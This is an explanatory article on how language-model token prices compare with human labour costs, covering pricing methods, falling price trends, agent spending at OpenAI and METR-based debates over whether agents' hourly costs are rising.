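# The cost of language model output compared with human hourly wages

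## How is a price per token turned into an hourly rate?

Companies that run language models charge by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long, while employers pay people by the hour. There are at least four ways to convert a price per token into an hourly rate. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its November 2026 prices, they give results ranging from five cents to forty dollars an hour. The range is so wide because each method holds something different equal between model and person: the number of words written, the time spent working, the volume of thought, or the finished piece of work.

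### Tokens and list prices

Software splits a text into tokens before the model processes it. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The ratio differs in other languages, and two models can split the same page into different numbers of tokens.

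Providers list prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input, cached input and output. Input is the text a customer sends, including instructions and documents. Cached input is text that the model has already processed and the provider has stored for reuse, and it is steeply discounted. Output is the text the model generates. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, shows that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens for input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports the same prices in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026); the input and output prices are 20% below those of the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the same input and output prices, according to the programmer Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026), so these figures are a fair guide to the top of the market.

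These are standard rates, but OpenAI charges 40% less for eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours. Its Ultrafast mode costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that.

Many models also produce reasoning tokens, which are working notes that do not appear in the answer. OpenAI bills them as output, so a short answer can cost far more than its length suggests. For example, Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost 11.55 cents at the "high" effort setting and 88.71 cents at "max", with the same list price per token.

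The mix of tokens matters even more in an agent run, which is one attempt at a task by a model that works in many steps with tools, for example searching files, editing code and running tests. At each step the model typically receives the record of the earlier steps again as input, so most of the tokens in a long run are repeated text. Suppose a run has 19 steps, each step adds about 2,600 tokens of new input and 2,600 of output, and everything from earlier steps is charged at the cached price. By the end the model has processed about a million tokens: 900,000 of cached input ($0.36), 50,000 of new input ($0.40) and 50,000 of output ($2.00). The total is $2.76, whereas charging all million tokens at the output price would give $40.

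Output makes up 5% of the tokens in this example but nearly 75% of the cost. Without the cache discount, the run would cost $9.60, which is why Willison calls the cheaper cached input great news for long agent sessions. The calculation leaves out the charge for writing text to the cache, which is $10 per million tokens for 30 minutes of storage and $20 for twelve hours. At the 30-minute rate, this charge would add at most $1.

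Analysts often average input and output prices into one blended price per million tokens. With three parts input to one part output, the blended price of GPT-6.2 Astra is $16. That ratio doesn't account for caching. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* uses seven parts cached input, two parts new input and one part output, which gives GPT-6 Astra a blended price of $7.70 per million tokens, compared with $50 for its output alone. The same weights give $5.88 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

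| One million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra | Cost |
|---|---|
| All output | $40.00 |
| Blended price (3 input : 1 output) | $16.00 |
| 7 cached input : 2 new input : 1 output | $5.88 |
| Illustrative agent run (90% cached input, 5% new input, 5% output) | $2.76 |

### Wages and labour cost

The price of an hour of human work also has two common meanings. The wage is what the worker earns. Labour cost is what the employer pays, including benefits, such as health insurance and pension contributions, and overhead, such as equipment and office space. If we assume, for example, that these extras come to 40% of the wage, a worker on $43 an hour costs the employer about $60.

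A business choosing between a model and a person should compare the token bill with labour cost, because that is what it could save, at least once it can cut the overhead. Many comparisons use the wage instead because wage figures are easier to find, which makes the person look cheaper than they are. The calculations below assume a labour cost of $60 an hour.

### Paying for written words

The simplest conversion counts only output tokens. Assuming a person drafts 1,000 words an hour, or about 1,333 tokens, human drafting at $60 an hour costs $45,000 per million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's output price is $40 per million tokens, less than a thousandth of that. At that price, the amount of text a person drafts in an hour costs about five cents.

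A faster writer narrows the price gap but doesn't close it. Advanced typists reach 120 words a minute, according to a Smithsonian magazine article on the speed of human thought. Nobody composes a report that fast, so this is an upper limit. At that speed, a writer would produce 9,600 tokens an hour at a cost of $6,250 per million, still more than 150 times the model's price.

The same calculation works for reading. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. At the non-fiction rate, a person reads about 19,000 tokens an hour. If their labour costs $60 an hour, reading a million tokens costs roughly $3,150, compared with the model's input price of $8.

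These ratios are arithmetically correct but measure labour poorly. The writer's hour includes deciding what to write, checking facts and deleting bad sentences, and a count of finished words leaves all of this out. The model's equivalent of that effort is in its input and reasoning tokens, which the calculation omits. If a model generated nine reasoning tokens for every visible one, the cost of its output would rise from five cents to fifty. Counting words suits jobs in which the text is the product and needs little preparation, such as a bulk translation or a few thousand product descriptions.

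### An hour on the clock

A second approach multiplies the output price per token by the number of tokens the model generates in an hour to get dollars per hour. At an assumed speed of 80 tokens a second, GPT-6.2 Astra would generate 288,000 tokens an hour, which would cost $11.52. Artificial Analysis lists a speed of 71 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra on the Korean edition of its model page, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*.

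The blog post *How much does an LLM charge per hour for its services?* applied this method to 2025 models. OpenAI's o3 cost $7.16 an hour, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $11.89, and the small model Devstral cost one cent an hour. The post compared these rates with average hourly wages, including $5.03 in India, $12.93 in Germany and $17.98 in Japan, and concluded that workers in Europe and Japan already cost more than the most expensive models.

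That conclusion does not follow, even leaving aside that the figures are wages. In an hour of running time, a model may do three hours' worth of human work, or only 20 minutes' worth. The hourly rate also makes a faster model look more expensive. If a provider doubled the speed at the same token price, the hourly rate would double, even though each task would cost the same and take half as long.

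The method also ignores the cost of input, as the post acknowledges. Benchmark figures for GPT-6 Astra show how much this matters. Artificial Analysis puts the model's average at $6.24 and 19.2 minutes per task, or about $19.50 per hour of running. Output alone, at 71 tokens a second and $50 per million tokens, would cost $12.78 an hour. The two measurements may not match exactly, but the first would be expected to be higher because it includes input.

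Clock time is still the right basis for some decisions. A company that keeps an agent running all day needs to know how much the agent can cost per hour, and it can calculate an hourly spending limit from the agent's speed and token mix.

### Thinking speed and digital workers

People think more words than they write, so a third conversion starts from the pace of thought. It comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The paper uses figures from around September 2025 to estimate how many people's worth of work OpenAI's computers could do on tasks that AI can already perform. This requires the number of tokens OpenAI can generate in a day and the number that correspond to one person's working day.

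Epoch estimated the first number, tokens per day, from both hardware and usage. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for running its models, enough for around 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, its main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The usage estimate was about 20 trillion, based on about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus another 25% from customers who connect their own software to the model. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

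For the second number, Epoch assumed that people think at around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, or 30,000 an hour. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 would give 80 million digital workers. At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price, 30,000 tokens cost $1.20, a fiftieth of the assumed labour cost.

To help judge how firm the 30,000 figure is, the table compares it with other human speeds and gives the price of the same number of tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra for each.

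| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens per hour | Cost from GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting (assumed) | 17 | 1,333 | $0.05 as output |
| Typing, advanced | 120 | 9,600 | $0.38 as output |
| Reading non-fiction | 238 | 19,000 | $0.15 as input |
| Thinking, Epoch AI's figure | 380 | 30,000 | $1.20 as output |

The web essay *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* reaches a similar order of magnitude by adding up a day's activities. For an office worker who uses language heavily, it estimates 197,000 tokens a day of reading, viewing and listening, 51,000 of conversation and 133,000 of inner speech. The total is 381,000 tokens over 16 waking hours, or about 24,000 an hour, which the essay presents as an upper bound.

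The essay's discussion of inner speech gives some reason to doubt Epoch's figure, though. When studies interrupt people at random moments and ask what was in their minds, people report inner speech in only 20 to 23% of the samples. At the essay's rate of 260 words a minute for active inner speech, an eight-hour day would contain about 38,000 tokens of it, roughly a sixth of Epoch's 240,000. Much of the rest of thought is images, feelings and ideas without words, and nobody knows how to count those in tokens.

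Epoch points out that even with an exact count, a token of human thought may not be worth the same as a token from GPT-5. GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens for translation than a person's thinking time would suggest, and more for software tasks. The thinking-speed conversion is therefore most useful for rough estimates of capacity, where an error of a factor of ten is tolerable, and much less useful for deciding whether to give a particular job to a person or a model.

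### The task-hour

Epoch's second method compares the tokens a model uses on a task with the time the task takes a person. It uses software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and timed skilled people doing them. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on one task-hour of work, meaning work that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the model takes. An eight-hour day of human work therefore corresponds to 800,000 to 8 million tokens. Dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens by this range gives 2.4 to 24 million digital workers, well below the 80 million estimated from thinking speed.

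Epoch was unsure how far to trust either method, so it combined them. The combined estimate had a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The world's largest employer, by comparison, has 2.1 million staff. An older approach, which divides available computing power by an estimate of what the human brain uses, would give only about 100,000. Epoch calls its estimate speculative and says OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people, since models can perform only some of the tasks in a job.

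At $10 per million output tokens, the same token counts put GPT-5's cost at $1 to $10 per task-hour. In Epoch's example, an engineer might be paid $50 to $100 for the same work. The engineer would therefore cost 5 to 100 times as much as the model, and more if the $50 to $100 is a wage that excludes the employer's other costs.

At GPT-6.2 Astra's output price instead of GPT-5's, the same range of tokens costs $4 to $40. At the upper end, the saving compared with a $60 hourly wage shrinks to one third. This calculation changes only the price, and GPT-6.2 Astra may need more or fewer tokens than GPT-5 did for the same work.

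It also assumes that every token is output. If Epoch's range includes every token the model processed, and the mix of tokens resembled the agent run above, a task-hour would cost between $0.28 and $2.76. If the range includes only output, input would add to the cost, and with the same mix a task-hour would cost between $5.50 and $55. An estimate of cost per task-hour is hard to use without the split between cached input, new input and output, and a bill for actual runs is more useful than an estimate.

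The task-hour is nevertheless the best of the four for comparing labour, because employers want a finished task, such as a debugged program, rather than a number of tokens or an hour of running time. It compares the cost of the same task done by a model and by a person. A model's speed, the length of its reasoning and the number of tokens it splits words into affect the comparison only through the final bill. The human cost of one task-hour is simply the cost of one hour of labour.

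This method requires timing people on real tasks, and the result holds only for tasks of that kind. It also holds only where the model can do the work, which becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR summarises that limit with the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which it estimates that a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the model itself takes. The provider also charges for the tokens used on tasks the model fails.

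## How fast have token prices fallen, and why have bills risen?

The price of a given level of performance has recently been falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. The price of the best model has not fallen that fast. GPT-6.2 Astra costs a little under half as much per token as GPT-4 did in 2023, but several times as much as OpenAI's main model of late 2025. Total spending has risen steeply among heavy users.

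These figures are compatible but matter for different decisions. A company that runs the same simple job every year, such as sorting support emails, can switch whenever a cheaper model can do it equally well, but a company that always wants the best model can't. In both cases, the bill depends on how much work people give the model as well as on the price.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

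Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, or standard test, fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Using six benchmarks, it took an older model's score as the target and listed the models that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time. A straight line on this scale means that the price falls by the same factor every year, and the slope gives that factor.

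One example is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions with four answer options each. GPT-4 got 33% of them right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The table lists the models that successively lowered the price of matching that score.

| Model | Release | Score | Blended price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 |
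| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 |

From GPT-4 to Phi 4, the price fell by a factor of more than 300 in 21 months, or a factor of about 27 per year. Epoch's trend line gives a factor of 40 per year because it also fits the models in between. The line starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's. Nearly all of the fall came in the first 14 months. From May to December 2024 the price hardly changed, although the available score rose from 39% to 53%.

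The figure of 900 needs more caution. It appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same questions, which fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. That is a 62-fold fall across four models, and extending the fitted line to a full year gives roughly 900. No price in the study dropped that far in twelve months. Epoch also noted that the fastest declines were recent and might not last, and its data stop in February 2025.

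A price per token also leaves out the number of tokens used, which reasoning can multiply. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch conceded that its price study did not account for reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to contamination, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, brought the token counts in by pricing whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the input, output, reasoning and cached tokens that each model used by the lowest prices on offer at the time, and then fitted this equation:

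log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

Here t is time, and β₂ is the rate at which the log of the cost changes for models with the same score. The logit rescales scores so that a point gained near 0% or 100% counts as a bigger step than a point gained near 50%.

One study found that costs fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, was similar but rests on only 21 data points. These figures cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. With every model included, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two.

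Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap between this rate and most of Epoch's range to the token counts, a later period (April 2024 to November 2025) that misses the market's rapid early changes, and a sample with almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The rate also depends on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7 in the lowest.

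The choice of test also affects the estimated rate of decline. The blog post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* tracks the cost of reaching fixed scores on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. It finds that the cost halves every 1.7 to 2.4 months, depending on the type of fit, which means it falls by a factor of 33 to 145 a year. Measuring costs instead of token prices therefore doesn't always give a yearly factor near 10.

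*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found much slower declines by holding the price tier fixed instead. It sorted models by input price into an economy tier (under $0.50 per million tokens), a mid tier ($0.50 to $5) and a flagship tier (over $5), and fitted a curve to the prices within each. Prices took 1.10 years to halve in the economy tier, 1.55 years in the mid tier and 3.59 years in the flagship tier, but the flagship curve explained only 3% of the variation in price, so there is hardly any trend in that tier.

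Sorting models by price hides much of the decline, because a much cheaper successor falls into a lower tier. Du's example of the mid tier runs from GPT-4 at $30 for input in March 2023, through GPT-4 Turbo at $10 and GPT-4o at $5, to GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025. The price halved about every six months, nearly three times as fast as the fitted mid-tier rate. But by Du's definition, the first two models belong in the flagship tier.

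| Study | What it follows | Latest data | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Token price of a fixed score | February 2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Du, economy tier | Input price of models under $0.50 | Early 2026 | 1.9 times |
| Du, mid tier | Input price of models from $0.50 to $5 | Early 2026 | 1.6 times |
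| Du, flagship tier | Input price of models over $5 | Early 2026 | 1.2 times, with almost no fit |

For comparisons with wages, 5 to 10 times a year is the most useful of these figures because it is measured at fixed performance and counts all the tokens. Epoch's own rough estimate in 2026 was the same. Labour costs usually change by a few per cent a year, so for a task that models can already do, the cost ratio (the token cost of the task divided by the labour cost of a person doing it) falls about as fast as the price. None of these datasets includes the GPT-6 models, so they can't show whether the pace held through 2026.

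Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut prices by a factor of about 3 a year. They looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room for a markup. They then divided out the falling price of hardware. One algorithmic improvement is distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large model's answers. Du attributes practically all of the price decline to software rather than hardware. But Du's software figure is a residual, so it contains whatever the calculation doesn't measure, which could include shrinking profit margins.

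### The price of the best model

The price of top models has gone both up and down. These are the blended prices of OpenAI's main models, assuming three input tokens for every output token. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 figures use the list prices in *GPT-5.2*, a post by Introl, a company that builds computing infrastructure.

| Model | Date | Blended price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
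| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 |
| GPT-5.1 | Late 2025 | $3.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $4.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $16.00 |

The price fell by 57% from the first row to the last, or about 20% a year. The decline was not steady. OpenAI raised its price by 40% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and GPT-6 Astra then cost about four times as much as GPT-5.2. If the trend in the first four rows had continued, the price would now be far below $16.

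The table also leaves out OpenAI's more expensive models outside its main line, such as o1-pro, a reasoning model that cost $150 per million tokens for input alone. Du found no trend in flagship prices because a company with a clearly better model can charge more for it, and the price falls once others catch up.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a much stronger model than GPT-4, so the 57% price drop understates how much value for money has improved. It's still the relevant figure for work that only the newest models can do.

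### Tokens per task

The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens, and the number of tokens can vary more than the price. Epoch's 2026 post compares two OpenAI models at about 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that accuracy at its high effort setting, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at its low setting.

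GPT-5.2's output cost $14 per million tokens, compared with $4.40 for o4-mini, according to Future AGI's *GPT 5.2 Chat latest vs o4-mini*. But GPT-5.2 used far fewer tokens to reach the same result, so its output cost about $70 in total, compared with about $189 for o4-mini.

Token use can also go up. Epoch was responding to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. The developer pays for the training once, but customers pay for the extra tokens on every task.

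The cost of running frontier models on benchmarks fits that explanation. Gundlach and colleagues found that it grew 3- to 18-fold a year, even as prices per token generally fell. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles.

Epoch agrees that a new ability can be expensive at first but expects the price to fall. In its example, if the price fell tenfold each year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch also says the decline might slow, because models below a certain size may never make good agents and small distilled models tend to look better on benchmarks than they are in use.

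Tokens per task have risen partly because tasks have become bigger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) points out that a person also costs twice as much for a job that takes twice as long. If a model's token use doubles along with the length of the job, its cost relative to a person stays the same. Whether agents have become more expensive per hour of human work is disputed, and settling the question requires data on agent runs rather than benchmark totals.

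### Why the bill can exceed the payroll

OpenAI has valued its researchers' use of coding agents at list prices. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the median researcher used more than $600 a day by mid-August, and that the 90th percentile was above $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users.

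A median of $2,400 is five times the cost of an eight-hour day at $60 an hour. OpenAI's researchers cost much more than $60 an hour, but a researcher would have to cost $300 an hour, or about $600,000 for a 2,000-hour year, for an eight-hour day to cost $2,400.

An Nvidia executive told Axios in April 2026 that the executive's team spent more on compute than on employees, though compute can include training models as well as using them. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes the token use of Peter Steinberger, the creator of the open-source agent software OpenClaw. At $60 an hour, $1.3 million a month would pay for about 125 full-time workers.

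None of this shows that a model costs more than a person for the same work, because a bill is the cost per task-hour times the number of task-hours. A $2,400 bill exceeds the person's daily cost of $480 however many task-hours it buys. If it buys 80, each costs $30, half the assumed labour cost of $60 an hour. If it buys 20, each costs $120, twice the labour cost.

OpenAI's September figures give running time, which is a poor substitute for task-hours. In mid-August, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, or about 25 hours a day per researcher. A tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 a day and the next 40% used at least $600, so the average bill must have been at least $940 a day per researcher, or about $38 per hour of running time.

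Volume accounts for much of the growth. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the increase was 13-fold. The growth then continued, according to *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, in which Emberson fitted trends to the value of researchers' usage at list prices. A better model can also raise demand. Willison guesses that access to GPT-6 Astra caused the August jump in OpenAI's figures.

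Because agents are cheap and always available, people also use them for work that nobody would have paid a person to do. OpenAI reports notable growth in the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs, and only some of that use replaces human hours. A large bill is therefore also weak evidence of savings, because the extra work may be worth much less than a person would have charged for it.

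OpenAI's figures are also valuations, since it doesn't pay itself list prices. Its real cost is the computing power, plus whatever it could have earned by selling that capacity to customers. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimate that running GPT-5 took about $4 billion of computing, or about two thirds of the $6 billion in revenue. That is an average over the whole business, so the margin on tokens sold at list price could be quite different.

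Du argues that the margin on reasoning models was once very large. OpenAI's o1 cost $15 per million input tokens, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then offered its reasoning model R1 at $0.55. Du concludes that the high price reflected market power, because no firm could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. The comparison shows that reasoning need not cost $15, but it doesn't establish what o1 cost to run, since R1 was a different model and DeepSeek may have accepted a thin margin or a loss.

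Customers on a flat-rate subscription may pay far less than list price for the same tokens, for as long as the seller is willing to offer the plan. OpenAI let OpenClaw's users run agents through a $23 monthly subscription. Anthropic barred its subscribers from using OpenClaw because it concluded that agents making thousands of requests a day were unsustainable at a flat rate.

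## What does an agent run cost next to a professional doing the same task?

When an agent completes a software task, its tokens usually cost less than a tenth of what a professional would charge for the same work. The difference is smaller if the professional already knows the project, and it can disappear when a customer pushes an agent to the limit of its ability. On open-ended problems, where results keep improving with more spending, people can become better value than agents after a few thousand dollars. Nearly all the data come from METR, which has timed people and run agents on the same tasks.

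### The human price

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested models on 170 tasks that take people from a second to 30 hours. They priced human time at $143.61 an hour, which is what a mid-level Google engineer earns on average if the yearly salary covers 2,000 hours of work. At that rate, over four fifths of the successful runs came in below a tenth of the human price, or under $14.36 for each hour a person would need. That is 24% of the $60 hourly labour cost assumed earlier. The comparison leaves out failed runs. Kwa and colleagues took the low cost of successful runs as a sign that agents could use much more computing per task and still compete with people on price.

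The number of human hours is less certain than the hourly rate. METR's times come mostly from contractors, skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average but no inside knowledge of the task. When METR gave contractors real issues from one of its own code repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. The table shows what three of these issues would cost at $143.61 an hour for both groups.

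| Job | Maintainer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 minutes, $12 | 81 minutes, $194 |
| Correct a statistical resampling step | 20 minutes, $48 | 113 minutes, $270 |
| Add comments to ten Python files | 5 minutes, $12 | 93 minutes, $223 |

An agent that fixed the missing-file error for 10% of the contractor's price would cost $19, which is more than the maintainer would cost. Models also struggled where the contractors did, failing in all 30 attempts to add the comments, a task that took a maintainer only five minutes.

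This is only a handful of issues from one repository, and the gap should be smaller on METR's benchmark tasks, which METR designed to need little background. Even so, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times are probably longer than an expert would need for equivalent work in a familiar job. But METR averages only successful attempts, which tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are.

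### Ord's case that hourly costs are rising

Agents' costs can be low on average and still be rising. Ord raises this concern in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), which defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon divided by the length of that horizon in human working time. If the cost of such a task grows faster than the horizon, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they take on longer work.

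Ord got this number using a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows the 50% time horizon each model achieves at a given budget per task, with both on logarithmic scales. He could not use METR's total spending on each model because METR runs a model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far past that point to be sure.

If a budget of *c* dollars gives a horizon of *h* hours, the hourly cost is *r = c/h*, and therefore:

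log h = log c − log r

All points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper lines lie further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the line that just touches the curve. The point of contact, which Ord calls the sweet spot, gives the model's lowest hourly cost. At that point, a 1% larger budget buys a 1% longer horizon. Beyond it the horizon grows more slowly than the budget, so the hourly cost climbs. (Ord describes the sweet spot as the place where diminishing returns set in. On an S-shaped curve they set in earlier, and the sweet spot is where the average cost is lowest.)

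Ord also marked a saturation point on each curve, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. At that point, it takes 10% more money to lengthen the horizon by 1%. Ord acknowledges that a tenth is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves flatten.

The last column of this table multiplies Ord's hourly cost by the task length.

| | Hourly cost | Implied budget per task |
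|---|---|---|
| Human engineer, at best | $120 | |
| Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sweet spot | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4, start of its final plateau | $13 | |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | |
| o3, at its full 1.5-hour horizon | $350 | $525 |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5, 2-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |

On these figures, increasing GPT-5's budget about 25 times makes its horizon less than three times as long. Across models, Ord found that longer horizons went with higher hourly costs. The correlation was weak at the sweet spots and also appeared at the saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend partly reflects spending that can't keep growing, and practical use of agents will fall further behind what they can do in tests.

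The dollar figures for o3 and GPT-5 are the weakest part of the argument. METR estimated them from the costs of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. Ord noticed that OpenAI's models looked oddly expensive and suspected that the true costs were several times lower. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others. Ord also used only a few models and did not plot hourly cost against release date, which is the most direct way to look for a trend. Replying to comments on the essay, Ord agreed that this subset of METR's data could raise the question but was not enough to answer it.

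Epoch AI objects that every model in the comparison was among the best available at its release, so the analysis misses the later fall in price. The price of a fixed level of performance was found to fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a task-hour that costs $120 at launch would cost $12 to $24 a year later. The problem Ord describes would then be a delay, and Ord's essay allows for a wait while costs come down.

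The horizon that Ord divides by is uncertain too. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the 2025 paper's main authors complained that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It finds that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, and then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This uneven relationship between human time and difficulty could make an agent's hourly cost fall as its horizon grows from 2 to 30 minutes and rise afterwards, which could account for some of the pattern Ord saw.

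### What successful runs actually cost

A 2026 reply to Ord, which its author linked in the comments on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, used METR's public data on individual runs. For each model, the author divided the token cost by the human cost on completed tasks with human times close to the model's 50% horizon (0.79 to 1.29 times the horizon). The median ratio for current frontier models was about 3%, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. For GPT-5, the median successful run on a task that takes a human one to two hours cost $1.29, or 1 to 2% of the labour cost at $60 an hour.

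According to the reply, this figure is so far below Ord's $120 mainly because Ord divides a spending cap by a horizon that is shorter than the tasks the cap has to pay for. METR's chart applies one maximum budget to every task and counts any run that hasn't finished within it as a failure. Raising the cap lets an agent finish some very long tasks, which raises the fitted 50% horizon, but the horizon remains much shorter than those tasks.

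Suppose an agent always costs $2 per task-hour, so it needs a spending cap of $16 to finish eight-hour tasks. If it fails many of them and its 50% horizon is two hours, Ord's method divides $16 by 2 and gives $8 an hour, four times the true rate. The reply found much larger errors in METR's data, where the method overstated the median hourly cost of successful tasks near the horizon by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the errors are so large and vary so much between models, the method can't reliably show whether costs are rising.

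The reply also tested whether progress depends on expensive runs by calculating an affordable 50% time horizon. This is the longest task for which the following probability is at least one half:

P(success within budget) = P(success) × P(cost within budget, given success)

The budget caps went as low as 1/32 of the human cost, which is about $9 for a two-hour task at METR's 2025 rate. From 2024 on, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months across the caps tested, about as fast as with no cap. The tightest caps excluded some models, so the trends under those caps are based on fewer data points.

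This is good evidence against Ord's conclusion, but the 3% figure describes favourable cases. A model's successes come disproportionately from tasks that suit it. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, two thirds of its successes would come from the tasks it never failed. The cost of those tasks is a poor guide to the cost of solving the others. When the author included failed runs, the median ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive, but changed little for most other models.

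The token prices are also approximate. METR's data include only a total token count for most runs, so the author multiplied it by the simple average of a model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. This ignores the discount for cached input. In the illustrative GPT-6.2 Astra run described earlier, a million tokens cost $2.76, whereas the simple average would be $24. If METR's totals include repeated input, the method may overstate the cost of long runs several times over, which would strengthen the reply's case. However, the author checked the method against a few tasks with exact costs and found it reasonable.

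Differences in agent software are harder to dismiss. In METR's 2025 paper, most models ran in a program that prompted them for one command at a time. The program for o1 prompted it for six possible commands at each step and had it score them all twice before choosing one. This method uses more tokens per step, whatever the model. At the horizon for 80% success, o1-preview and o1 had notably higher cost ratios than the other models, and their software may be part of the reason. The reply argues that such differences would have to change costs by a large factor to hide a trend.

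The human side of the ratio matters more to an employer. If a maintainer would finish in a fifth to an eighteenth of the contractor's time, a ratio of 3% rises to between 15% and 54%. The agent is still cheaper, but by a factor of two to seven instead of more than thirty. That range applies to work where knowing the code saves a lot of time.

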